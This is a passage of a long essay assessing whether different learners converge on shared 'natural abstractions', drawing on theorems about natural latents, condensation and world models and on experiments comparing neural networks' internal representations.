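### What counts as general-purpose

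The 2024 essay lists similarities that systems might need in order to share abstractions. Wentworth accepts only one of these, that the systems need mostly the same environment. He says their pressures and goals can differ, as long as these reward general-purpose capability and the systems achieve it. He expects a fully general agent to be able to use nearly all the natural abstractions around it, though it may learn some only when it needs them. A weaker agent will use some of them, and two weaker agents will use more similar sets if they have similar senses or goals.

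This version avoids the truism about identical systems, a concern raised in the essay, because an octopus-like alien and a computer program could both meet Wentworth's conditions. But the argument now depends almost entirely on what "general-purpose" means. If it means "able to use nearly all the natural abstractions", then general-purpose agents can share abstractions simply by definition.

*Natural Abstractions* reports that, as of 2023, Wentworth's candidate for the class of minds that converge was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". Local selection improves a system by small steps, as evolution and neural network training do. This definition isn't circular, because it doesn't mention abstractions. But it restricts the class to agents that developed in a similar way. If no series of small improvements leads to some useful abstraction, every system in the class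 will lack it, and what they agree on will partly reflect how they developed.

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* starts from the learners instead, and treats a concept as natural to the degree that it is favoured by the inductive biases (built-in preferences for some patterns over others) of most learning algorithms that can learn our universe efficiently. Efficient learners then favour natural abstractions by definition. The difficult question is how many natural abstractions there are, and there could be hardly any.

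Wentworth gave a more promising account in his exchange with Soto about gases. Some goals reward general ability because the agent won't find out until late exactly what it has to do. He compared this to a board game whose players learn the winning condition only near the end. Early on, a good player will collect resources, information and tools that would help under most winning conditions. A commenter on the 2024 essay similarly argued that any environment has a few levers that control much of what happens in the long run. Agents with very different long-term goals will all want to control these levers, so they will all need to understand them.

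This makes generality depend on the tasks an agent might face, which can be described without mentioning the agent's concepts. But the range of tasks has to be limited, because an agent on the pixel board that had to be ready for every possible rule would have no abstraction left. Similarly, the argument about levers works only if goals are varied enough to prevent specialisation but not so varied that every detail matters to somebody. Human goals are probably like this, since hardly anyone cares where a particular air molecule is, but neither argument establishes whether the goals of capable agents in general are too.

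### Stopping at the first solution

Even a general agent might learn too few of the available abstractions. Charlie Steiner argues in *Take 5* that neural networks, and perhaps people, don't learn all the useful ones. Once a network has learned one way to solve a problem, learning a second doesn't improve its score, so training doesn't push it to do so. Machine learning researchers call a form of this *gradient starvation*.

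Suppose a network is learning to tell oaks from pines, and in all its photographs the oaks stand on grass and the pines on sand. Under a common training rule, the push that each feature receives is proportional to

1/(1 + eᶻ)

where z measures the network's confidence in the right answer. At the start z is 0 and the factor is 0.5. When the network has learned to look at the ground and is about 150 to 1 confident (z = 5), the factor is 0.0067. The shape of the leaves now gets a push about 75 times weaker than at the start, and the network may never learn to use it. Encouraging the network to explore helps, but Steiner points out that a network that finds a better method often forgets the old one.

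Two agents could learn different abstractions even if the same ones are available to both, because each may stop searching once it finds one that works. If each of 30 problems has three equally good solutions, and each agent keeps the first one it finds, two agents that choose independently will agree on about ten problems. Agents with similar biases will agree on more, but then their biases explain the extra agreement.

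More varied experience partly solves this problem. A photograph of an oak on sand makes the network's shortcut fail, and training on that error pushes the network to learn about leaves. General agents should therefore rely less on shortcuts than narrow ones do. But if two abstractions work equally well on every task an agent meets, learning both still won't improve its performance.

### Two agents who predict alike

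Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorem about natural latents is more precise than any of these arguments. It concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each has a model that explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. Wentworth and Lorell make two assumptions:

- Agreement: Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
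- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ_A in Alice's model, and independent given Λ_B in Bob's.

Alice wants a guarantee that, whichever latent Λ_B Bob chooses, her latent Λ_A is a function of it, so that anyone who knew Λ_B could work out Λ_A. The theorem is that she has this guarantee if and only if Λ_A is a natural latent, which means that X₁ and X₂ must each also determine Λ_A.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. If Λ_A is natural, then Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given any value of Λ_B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal Λ_A, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value, so each value of Λ_B fixes the value of Λ_A. For the other direction, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially mediates. Alice's guarantee has to cover both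 choices, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine Λ_A on their own.

The result also survives small errors. If mediation fails by at most ε_med bits and redundancy by at most ε_red bits, then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

This bound holds for any quantity that each part nearly determines, even one that doesn't mediate between the parts. In the example of the 2,000 coin flips, Bob's latent could be the coin's bias, and Alice's quantity could be the median of the first batch. The bias mediates exactly and the median's redundancy error is 0.058 bits, so someone who knows the bias should have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

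### What the theorem takes for granted

The first assumption already includes a good deal of convergence. Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume that the two agents' predictions have converged, then ask when the agents' concepts will translate. The theorem gives no reason to expect the predictions to agree.

An older theorem, proved by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962, provides part of a reason. If neither of two Bayesian agents gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible, their forecasts will almost certainly become arbitrarily close as they see the same data. However, the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. For example, people who expect emeralds to be green and people who expect them to be grue won't disagree about a single observation until the year 3000. Agents with different senses may also not see the same data, as the theorem requires. But Alice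 and Bob need to agree only about X₁ and X₂, so a colour camera and a black-and-white one could satisfy the assumption for shapes.

The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because a translation between latents can exist without anyone using it. Bob's latent for two chunks of gas could be the complete state of every molecule in one of them. The temperature is a function of that state, so the theorem holds, but Bob may never have calculated a temperature. If the function is as hard to compute as decrypting a message, he may be unable to. Nor can anyone recover his latent from the temperature.

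Translation is still valuable, and the theorem helps explain what survives when scientific theories change. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists can make their concepts compatible with future theories by working with natural latents. For example, someone who doesn't know the Earth's mass can use one satellite's orbit to help predict another's, because either orbit reveals the mass. Once the mass is known, one orbit is no further help in predicting the other. The mass is therefore approximately a natural latent over the two orbits, and any later theory that predicts the same orbits and explains the connection between them must contain a quantity from which the mass can be calculated. General relativity contains such a quantity. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that Newton's concept of force will survive, since a physicist can use curvature instead to calculate the orbits from the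 mass.

Wentworth and Lorell say convergence wasn't their main focus, but they offer two reasons to expect agents to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, so it suits a system that has to pass information through a narrow channel. For example, someone who has seen the first 1,000 coin flips could help a friend predict the next 1,000 by sending every result. Sending only the number of heads takes 10 bits and is just as useful, and a rough estimate of the bias fits into five or six bits with little loss. A natural latent is also the largest variable that every part determines, so it suits a system that can't rely on any single input. Both reasons are plausible, but they are premises about how agents work, and Wentworth and Lorell present them as intuitions, not theorems.

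### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat, in *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025), tries to show that agents will agree on how to divide information into concepts. According to *A summary of condensation*, he was motivated by the problem that there often seem to be many arbitrary ways to cut a model of the world into pieces. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, describes Eisenstat's theory as similar to Wentworth's in its goals and methods, but starting from the problem of storing information efficiently.

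Ordinary compression makes a body of data as small as possible, but answering a simple question may then require unpacking all of it. Condensation also saves space, but it sorts the information into separate pieces so that a typical question requires only a few of them. *Condensation and relevance* calls this property local relevance.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, two pictures share the same green lines but have different purple ones. Suppose the green lines take 100 bits to describe and each set of purple lines takes 60. A single compressed file needs 220 bits, and a reader who wants one picture has to read all of it. Separate files for the two pictures need 320 bits in total, but the reader needs only 160 of them. Three files, one for the green lines and one for each set of purple lines, need 220 bits in total and 160 for either picture, the minimum for both. Anyone who stores the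 pictures this efficiently will have a file that contains the green lines, or the same information under other labels.

According to *Elementary condensation*, Eisenstat's central claim is roughly that there is a right answer to what the concepts in some data are, and that any two agents who carve up the data well enough will agree on it. This is closer to convergence than a theorem about translation is, because it is about the pieces into which agents sort what they know. But the agents have to be trying to answer the same questions. Someone who never needs to look at the second picture has no reason to keep the green lines in a separate file. The agents also have to organise their knowledge nearly as well as possible, and a network that stops at the first adequate solution may not do so.

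### What success requires an agent to know

Both theories leave out the agent's goals. A *selection theorem* proves that any system that does well enough under a certain selection pressure must have a certain internal property. Such a theorem could supply the missing premise about minds.

The best-known early attempt was the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Wentworth explains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that they proved much less. Their proof shows that an optimal regulator with no unnecessary noise is equivalent to one that first works out the values of the system's variables and then acts on them. It doesn't show that the regulator does this internally, and a device that always does the same thing can pass their test.

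In Wentworth's repaired version, the agent sees some data about a system and stores a summary before it receives a signal that determines which game it is playing. If the possible games are varied enough, the smallest summary that still allows perfect play must preserve everything the data reveal about the system. An agent that knew its game in advance could store less. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* points out that, for a fixed goal, a model of the outcomes is enough to maximise expected utility, but the minimum needed is a model of the utility.

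It is also hard to infer an agent's internal structure from its behaviour. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* argues that the original theorem and its simpler variants may help characterise agents' behaviour but establish nothing about their structure. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, keep the link between regulation and models by changing what it means to have a model. They show that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having a model.

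### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Two results from Google DeepMind avoid some of these problems by showing how to extract a model from a successful agent's decisions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider agents that keep doing well when someone intervenes in their environment. They prove that, for almost all tasks of a certain kind, one can work out what causes what in the environment from the agent's choices under many such interventions.

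A simple case shows how. A farmer covers her crop whenever frost is more likely than not. Let p be the ordinary chance of frost, which we don't know. Now suppose that someone forces a frost with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone, and that the farmer knows this. The chance of frost becomes

q + (1 − q)p

If she starts covering the crop when q reaches 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p is 0.2. Richens and Everitt apply the same method to mixtures of interventions on all the relevant variables, and recover both the probabilities and the direction of cause and effect. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

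The reconstruction covers only the variables that affect the agent's utility. Two agents with different goals may therefore need causal models with nothing in common. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the environment, as when a forecaster predicts the weather. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions that do influence it.

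Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, all of them visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem is that the agent's policy then determines the probability P of moving from one state to another after any action, with an error of at most

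√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by offering the agent choices. For example, a robot has to pull a lever 100 times, and each pull may open a gate. Before it starts, the robot can choose as its goal either that the gate opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. A competent robot will pick the likelier goal. If it switches goals at about k = 30, the gate must open on roughly 30% of pulls.

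If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of 50 steps and 0.024 for goals of 1,000 steps. For a rare event with P = 0.001, the bound at 1,000 steps is about 0.0015, which is larger than the probability itself, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about it. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next step needn't have learned any of these probabilities.

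They tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. An ordinary policy for a single goal couldn't have revealed so much, because a choice of one of 5 actions in each of 20 states holds only 46 bits, while a full description of such an environment can require 1,900 separate numbers.

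### A shared model without shared abstractions

These theorems define a capable agent by what it achieves, so the complaint that "general-purpose" is circular does not apply to them. They also establish a form of the agreement in predictions that Wentworth and Lorell had to assume. If Alice and Bob both succeed at enough long tasks in the same environment, their policies must encode nearly the same probabilities.

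The two theorems may not combine into a single argument for convergence, from success to shared predictions and from there to translatable concepts, because nearly identical predictions may not be close enough for the second step. The two engineers who disagreed about a communication line had distributions that were close by a standard measure, but their natural latents still differed by a million bits. Richens and colleagues also warn that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. They recover the true dynamics of the environment, which may not match the model the agent itself uses.

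A bigger gap is that the shared model contains no abstractions. The theorem starts from a list of states that the researchers provide, and any of those states can be a goal, so a competent agent can't ignore the differences between them. For the pixel board, the list would have an entry for each combination of colours and cursor position, and none for "top half". If the researchers list a gear's angle and speed instead of its atoms, the agent must model angle and speed, but only because the researchers had already chosen that abstraction.

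The theorem doesn't limit the agent's memory either. An agent could store the whole model as a table, or act as if it had the model without ever writing it down. Wentworth's argument about limited resources includes the constraint that makes agents abstract, but it is unproven, and the proofs of the selection theorems leave that constraint out. A theorem about agents that must succeed at many tasks with little memory would support convergence better than either. It would also have to address the possibility that several different summaries are equally small and equally good.

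Later work has relaxed other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops the requirement that the agent sees everything, so the result covers more realistic agents. Dropping this requirement doesn't make the agent's world model an abstraction. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) assumes that different world models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions.

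### Goals that nobody could pursue

*Abstractions are not Natural* ends by calling for a different kind of theorem. It might show that an agent can't pursue a goal any better than at random unless the goal is framed in terms of the objective abstractions. An agent could still have a goal that ignores them, but it would succeed only by chance, so any agent that reliably succeeded would have goals that we could state in those terms.

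One can prove a restricted version in a few lines. Let a be the agent's action, U the utility it hopes for, and Λ the later value of some abstraction. Suppose that the action affects U only by way of Λ. Then

E[U | a] = Σ P(λ | a) V(λ), where V(λ) = E[U | Λ = λ]

and the sum runs over the possible values λ of the abstraction. If V(λ) is the same for every λ, all actions have the same expected utility, and choosing at random is as good as any plan. If V(λ) varies, the agent loses nothing by pursuing V in place of U, and V is a goal about the abstraction.

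Gases fit this well. Suppose an agent wants one particular molecule to be in the left half of a box an hour from now. Heating the gas leaves the chance at one half. If the agent fits a partition and pumps gas across until 80% of it is on the left, the chance rises to 80%, but the agent has done this by controlling the density on each side. If it cares instead about the tenth binary digit of the molecule's position, nothing it does to the gas will help. Wentworth mentioned this case to Soto as a loophole, since no summary would help someone predict that digit.

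The proof assumes that actions matter only through Λ, which is often false. The original pixel board has no large-scale summary that carries redundant information, yet System A gets a perfect score on it, because each cell keeps the colour the system gives it. If whatever lasts over time counts as an objective abstraction, as in the telephone theorem, then every cell on the board counts, and every possible scoring rule is framed in objective abstractions.

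The same thing happens outside games. In 1989 the IBM physicists Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface. In a warm gas, the position of one xenon atom is the sort of detail that a good summary leaves out. On the nickel, cooled to about 4 degrees above absolute zero, the atoms stayed where the physicists put them. If the atoms' positions became objective abstractions because somebody could control them, the proposed theorem would amount to little more than the claim that nobody can pursue a goal they can't influence.

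To avoid this, a theorem would need to define the objective set without reference to what agents can control, then prove that their actions have predictable effects only through that set. It would also have to show that successful agents use the abstractions internally, since V might depend on only a small part of Λ and the agent might store its plan as a table. Nobody seems to have proved such a theorem. Richens and colleagues take the achievable goals as given and work out what an agent must know to reach them. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) offers selection theorems for robust decisions under uncertainty. It also addresses what success requires of an agent, whereas the 2024 essay is about which goals allow success.

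## Experiments on neural networks and what agreement shows

Without a theorem of this kind, the evidence for convergence has to come from actual learners. Neural networks are convenient because researchers can train hundreds of them on a simulated world whose right abstractions are already known, then check which abstractions the networks have learned. In 2021, Wentworth planned to test convergence this way.

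### Orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used Newton's laws to simulate planets circling a star, and trained a network to predict where each planet would be next. The network was a transformer, the type behind current language models, with 109 million adjustable parameters. After training on ten million simulated solar systems, it predicted the orbits in new ones with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

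Accuracy alone doesn't reveal how a network makes its predictions. Vafa and colleagues therefore retrained the network briefly on small new tasks and looked at how it generalised. A few examples fit many different rules, so the rule a network learns from them shows which situations it treats alike. If the network had organised its knowledge around Newton's variables (relative positions, velocities and masses), its answers to a new task built from those variables should have depended only on them. Across 100 such tasks, it tended to give similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

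Next they retrained the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They repeated this with 10,000 solar systems, then used a formula-searching program to find the law of gravity that the network's predictions implied. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. In one of them the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, so distance made no difference. A comparison model that received the true variables gave Newton's law every time.

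The comparison is a little unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a network trained on positions had little chance of learning the masses. The comparison model was given them. But the lack of masses can't explain why the network's law of gravity leaves out distance.

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on transcripts of the board game Othello until their top-ranked next move was legal about 90% of the time. They then retrained one to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. This suggests that the network tended to group boards by the moves they allow, which is enough for continuing transcripts, the only task it was originally trained to do. The result fits the theory of state abstraction, in which an agent can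 merge any situations that its task doesn't require it to keep apart.

### Kepler or Newton

The planets in the simulation didn't pull on each other, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. A network could therefore predict the orbits as Johannes Kepler did in the seventeenth century, by working out the shape of the ellipse and continuing along it, without using the concept of force.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for changes that would make a transformer learn about forces. One problem was how the original network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and gave every bin a random code to start with, so at first the codes didn't reflect which bins were next to each other. Even after training, Liu and colleagues could recover the true coordinates from the codes with an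 R² of only 0.86, and a network without reliable distances can't calculate an inverse-square force. They gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the positions during training, which made the networks less sensitive to their own small errors when predicting many steps ahead.

These two changes produced accurate predictions, but the networks still didn't represent force precisely. That took a third change, which was to limit how much of the past the network could use. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

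**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + **a**(t)Δt²

where **r** is the planet's position and **a** is its acceleration due to gravity. A network that receives only the last two positions already has what it needs for the first two terms, so all it has to work out is the acceleration. A network that receives the last 100 positions has another option. Any ellipse with the Sun at the right place satisfies

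|**r**| = ℓ − Ax − By

for some fixed numbers ℓ, A and B. Three accurate positions are enough to find these three numbers, and with a hundred positions the network can average out the noise.

Liu and colleagues tested how well a linear formula could recover each kind of quantity from the networks' internal activity. The table gives the approximate R².

| | Network given the last 2 positions | Network given the last 100 positions |
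|---|---|---|
| **Gravitational force** | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| **Shape of the ellipse** | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The two networks learned from the same simulated world with the same objective, but a single setting determined which description each favoured. Both descriptions are correct in this world, because elliptical orbits follow from the inverse-square law. A defender of convergence can therefore say that each network found part of one structure, as the two schools of navigators did.

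But the result is hard to reconcile with Wentworth's argument that correct and efficient reasoning has to use the natural abstractions. If those abstractions are the forces, the network with the longer memory predicted more accurately over long stretches without representing them precisely. If they include both forces and ellipses, which one a learner uses depends on how much it can remember and how noisy its data are.

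Liu and colleagues argue that only the force-based network has learned the mechanism. They speculate that it should also predict better in situations unlike its training data, which is plausible because an ellipse no longer describes the orbit once a second star passes by. Their readings show only that one can extract force from a network's activity, not that the network uses it to make predictions.

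### Fifty networks and a spring

The networks in that experiment differed in how much of the past they received. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, examined networks that differed only in the random numbers they started from. They gave each network a choice between two standard formulations of mechanics. Let x be the displacement of a weight on a spring and v its velocity, in units that make the constants equal to 1. Its kinetic energy T is ½v² and its potential energy V is ½x². Physicists can describe the motion with either of two functions:

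- the Hamiltonian, T + V, which is the total energy
- the Lagrangian, T − V

The Hamiltonian and the Lagrangian each have their own rule for calculating the acceleration, and for the spring both rules give −x. Fu and colleagues' network learns a function S of position and velocity for each physical system. It then predicts the acceleration from a weighted mixture of 172 expressions built from S and its rates of change. The mixture can reproduce the Hamiltonian rule, the Lagrangian rule and many others.

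Fu and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of several systems. The weights varied a lot between networks, but the main pattern of activity in the final layer was strongly correlated between most of them. The researchers concluded that the networks had learned the same theory. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the activities in that layer add up to the predicted acceleration. Any two accurate networks must agree on that total, whatever theory they have learned, and this alone will tend to make their main patterns similar.

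A better test compared each network's S with a mixture c₁T + c₂V. S resembles the Hamiltonian if c₁ and c₂ have the same sign, and the Lagrangian if they have opposite signs. When the networks were trained on only a spring or a pendulum, more than 90% of them learned something like the Hamiltonian. As the researchers added gravity, a spring obeying special relativity and two invented systems, the networks tended to switch to the Lagrangian and used fewer of the 172 expressions. So more varied training data narrowed the range of theories, as people who expect general agents to converge would predict.

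Fu and colleagues suggest that the Lagrangian survives because it is the only accurate kind of description among those available. But they also explain that they presented the data as positions and velocities, which the Lagrangian rule uses directly, whereas the Hamiltonian rule requires momentum. In relativity, momentum isn't proportional to velocity, so this choice of variables made the Hamiltonian harder to use for the relativistic spring and the two invented systems. The choice doesn't explain why the switch began with ordinary gravity, where momentum is still proportional to velocity. The preference for the Lagrangian also wasn't always clear. For the relativistic spring, the researchers could fit the terms of either theory to the final layer's activity almost equally well, with an R² of 0.9999 for the Lagrangian and 0.9995 for the Hamiltonian. The gap was much larger for a double pendulum,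 at 0.97 and 0.73.

The starting numbers also affected whether a network succeeded. Some networks learned the spring but failed at the pendulum, while others got as far as gravity. A few failed on an early system but recovered after training on harder ones. Networks trained on the harder systems first ended up relying on different expressions.

### Several right answers

In an older experiment, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda (2023) trained small networks on group operations, such as combining two shuffles of a deck into one, or adding hours on a clock. On a clock with seven hours, for example, one can represent the number n by a rotation through n/7 of a full turn, and add two numbers by doing one rotation after the other. Rotations of 2n/7 or 3n/7 of a turn work just as well, and any others are mirror images of these three or add nothing new. Mathematicians call each such scheme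 a representation of the group, and they can list all the basic ones for any finite group, so they knew every right answer in advance.

According to *Natural Abstractions*, Chughtai and colleagues found that different networks learned different representations, and in different orders, even when the networks had the same architecture and received the data in the same order. This is a very clear case of networks learning different members of an objective set. The structure of the task determines a discrete list of representations, and each network learns some of them, but the task doesn't determine which ones.

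Later researchers disagreed about how these networks work. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Dashiell Stander and colleagues analysed networks trained on shuffles of five or six objects and described a different method, which relies on sorting the shuffles into subsets of equal size. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) then found further structure that partly unifies the two accounts. Experts can disagree about which abstraction a tiny network uses even on a fully understood problem, so claims about large networks need more care still.

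### The Platonic representation hypothesis

For networks trained on photographs or ordinary text, nobody has a list of right answers, so researchers compare the networks with each other. Early results were mixed. According to *Natural Abstractions*, different image networks often learn similar features and learn to classify examples in a similar order, but separate training runs of BERT, an early language model, generalised differently to new tasks.

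In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become larger and more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we perceive are shadows of a more perfect reality.

Their main evidence came from 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A network turns each picture or caption into a long list of numbers, and one can treat two items as similar if their lists are close together. For each picture, Huh and colleagues found the ten other pictures closest to it according to an image network. They then found the ten captions closest to its own caption according to a language network, and counted how many of the ten were the same items in both cases. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are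 the sets of k nearest neighbours that two networks give for item i, then the score for n items is

(1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Two unrelated networks would score about k/(n − 1), roughly 0.01 here. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for a standard image network and a standard language network. This is nearly fourteen times the chance level, but only one or two of the ten neighbours match.

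Huh and colleagues found that the score rose with the capability of the language network. They found only a weak trend with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a more demanding measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of items instead of just the nearest ones.

### Four re-examinations

Researchers have since questioned both the measurements and their interpretation. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score higher even when they have nothing in common. For a fixed number of items, the CKA expected by chance increases with the length of the networks' lists of numbers. Greater depth also raises chance scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A network with 32 layers and one with 12 allow 384 comparisons, and the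 best of 384 chance results will be higher than a typical one.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, and then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and took a score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded as the new zero point τ. The calibrated score is

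(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.30 with a τ of 0.20 would therefore become 0.125.

In 204 pairs of image and language networks, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language network's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues proposed a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them.

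Koepke and colleagues thought even this was too generous. In a collection of only 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a particular car may be any other vehicle. With millions of items, an image network might pick a different car in the same pose, while a language network might pick a caption about the same model of car. When the researchers searched 15 million items, the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of networks of the same type kept their agreement as the collection grew, so a larger collection doesn't necessarily lower the score. But agreement between images and text also stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection. The researchers concluded that image and language networks agree about broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that the upward trend levels off for recent language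 networks.

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues, in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, challenged the idea that the agreement is only local. They connected all the items in each network's representation by the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two trees had in common. The overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs and generally increased with the size of the networks. Next they required a shared link to have a similar length in both networks, after adjusting for overall scale, and gave it the weight

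exp(−|log d_A − log d_B|/τ)

where d_A and d_B are the two lengths and τ now measures how much mismatch they allowed. At τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to about 0.39. At this setting the average calibrated agreement between trees fell to 35% of its original value, and at τ = 0.01 it fell to 5.5%. Agreement between neighbours fell at almost the same rate.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that much of the dispute comes from using tests of agreement that differ in strength. For example, if one network puts three items at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth, and another puts them at 1, 4 and 9, the networks agree on the order of the neighbours but not on the distances. Agreement on all distances implies agreement on neighbours, but not the other way round. The original hypothesis amounts to a claim about agreement on the strongest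 test, but its main evidence comes from one of the weakest.

Shi and colleagues also found problems with the re-examinations. Every minimum spanning tree includes a link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these made up about 88% of the links that pairs of trees shared, so the apparent global agreement was mostly local agreement. They also traced the loss of the trend in CKA to choosing the best layers. For the LLaMA family of language networks, calibrating the best match changed its correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, the trend with size kept its direction after calibration. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

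All four re-examinations found agreement above chance between networks trained separately on images and on text. But this agreement is fairly coarse, and its relation to capability depends on the measure. It is much stronger evidence that capable learners share some broad categories than that they are approaching one complete model of reality. Neighbour overlap also doesn't show which abstractions a network uses when it makes a prediction.

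### What else could produce the agreement

Even if later work settles these disputes and finds close agreement between all large networks, this would not show that the world singles out the abstractions they share. Other explanations also predict agreement, and evidence can't favour one hypothesis over another if both predict it equally well, as with green and grue emeralds.

The simplest explanation for the agreement is that the networks learn from the same kind of data. People took the photographs and wrote the text, and they mostly recorded objects that interest them and are a convenient size for people. The captions in the Wikipedia collection describe pictures that people had already chosen. Even a language network learns indirectly from human sight, because people who can see wrote its text. Adding satellite images and medical scans would widen the data considerably, but people also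 decided what those instruments should record.

Animals are a partial check on this explanation, because nobody chose their visual experience for them. *Natural Abstractions* quotes a survey in which Jan Kirchner notes that individual nerve cells respond to edges at a particular angle in fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques. Yet these cells form a pinwheel pattern in the brains of only some species. The edge detectors are good evidence that at least one abstraction doesn't depend on human photographs. But an edge is much simpler than an apple, and a way of detecting edges can be close to optimal for almost any natural scene. It is harder to say whether turtles and macaques sort fruit into the same categories.

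Learners may also agree because of how they are built and trained. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* illustrates this with sharks and dolphins, which look alike and both have a backbone. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same water but have no backbone, and they look very different. Abstractions may likewise converge only among learners that already share some feature besides their environment.

The essay's main example is an experiment by Stanislav Fort and colleagues on image classifiers, which ordinarily can mistake a slightly altered picture of an apple for a toaster. They trained classifiers on stacks of the same picture at several resolutions and required the classification to stay the same at each one. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. When a picture of a cloud was altered to pass for a mountain, for instance, the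 cloud gained a dark outline and its white became snow. An elephant altered to pass for a dinosaur turned green and grew spikes.

The essay interprets the result to mean that human-like concepts of mountains and elephants are convergent for networks trained on pictures from the internet, but only if the networks have some such constraint. That is a fair description of what Fort and colleagues found, but someone who believes in natural abstractions can give another explanation that predicts the same result. A real elephant is still an elephant when it walks away and looks smaller and less detailed. The resolution requirement gave the classifiers this kind of information about the world, which separate photographs had not made them use. On this view, the ordinary classifiers had learned the objective category badly, and the constraint corrected them.

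### Pressures that every learner shares

The first comment under *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* questions whether the two hypotheses differ much. If learners converge because they are under similar pressures, the important pressures may be ones that nearly all learners share, namely to predict accurately and to use little time and memory. If these pressures are enough, almost any mind would converge. The commenter adds that if learners must share further pressures, the hypothesis loses the kind of strength that made it interesting.

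The essay accepts much of this. Computation uses resources in every physical system, so there is always some reason to compress what one knows. Describing an apple atom by atom takes about 10²⁵ numbers, but a few, such as its position and momentum, are often enough to predict where it will go. The essay predicts that bodies in space will be a common abstraction among animals, people, image networks and programs that compress video. It also predicts that aliens will have arithmetic and geometry, and categories like "container" and "obstacle" if they live at a similar scale to ours.

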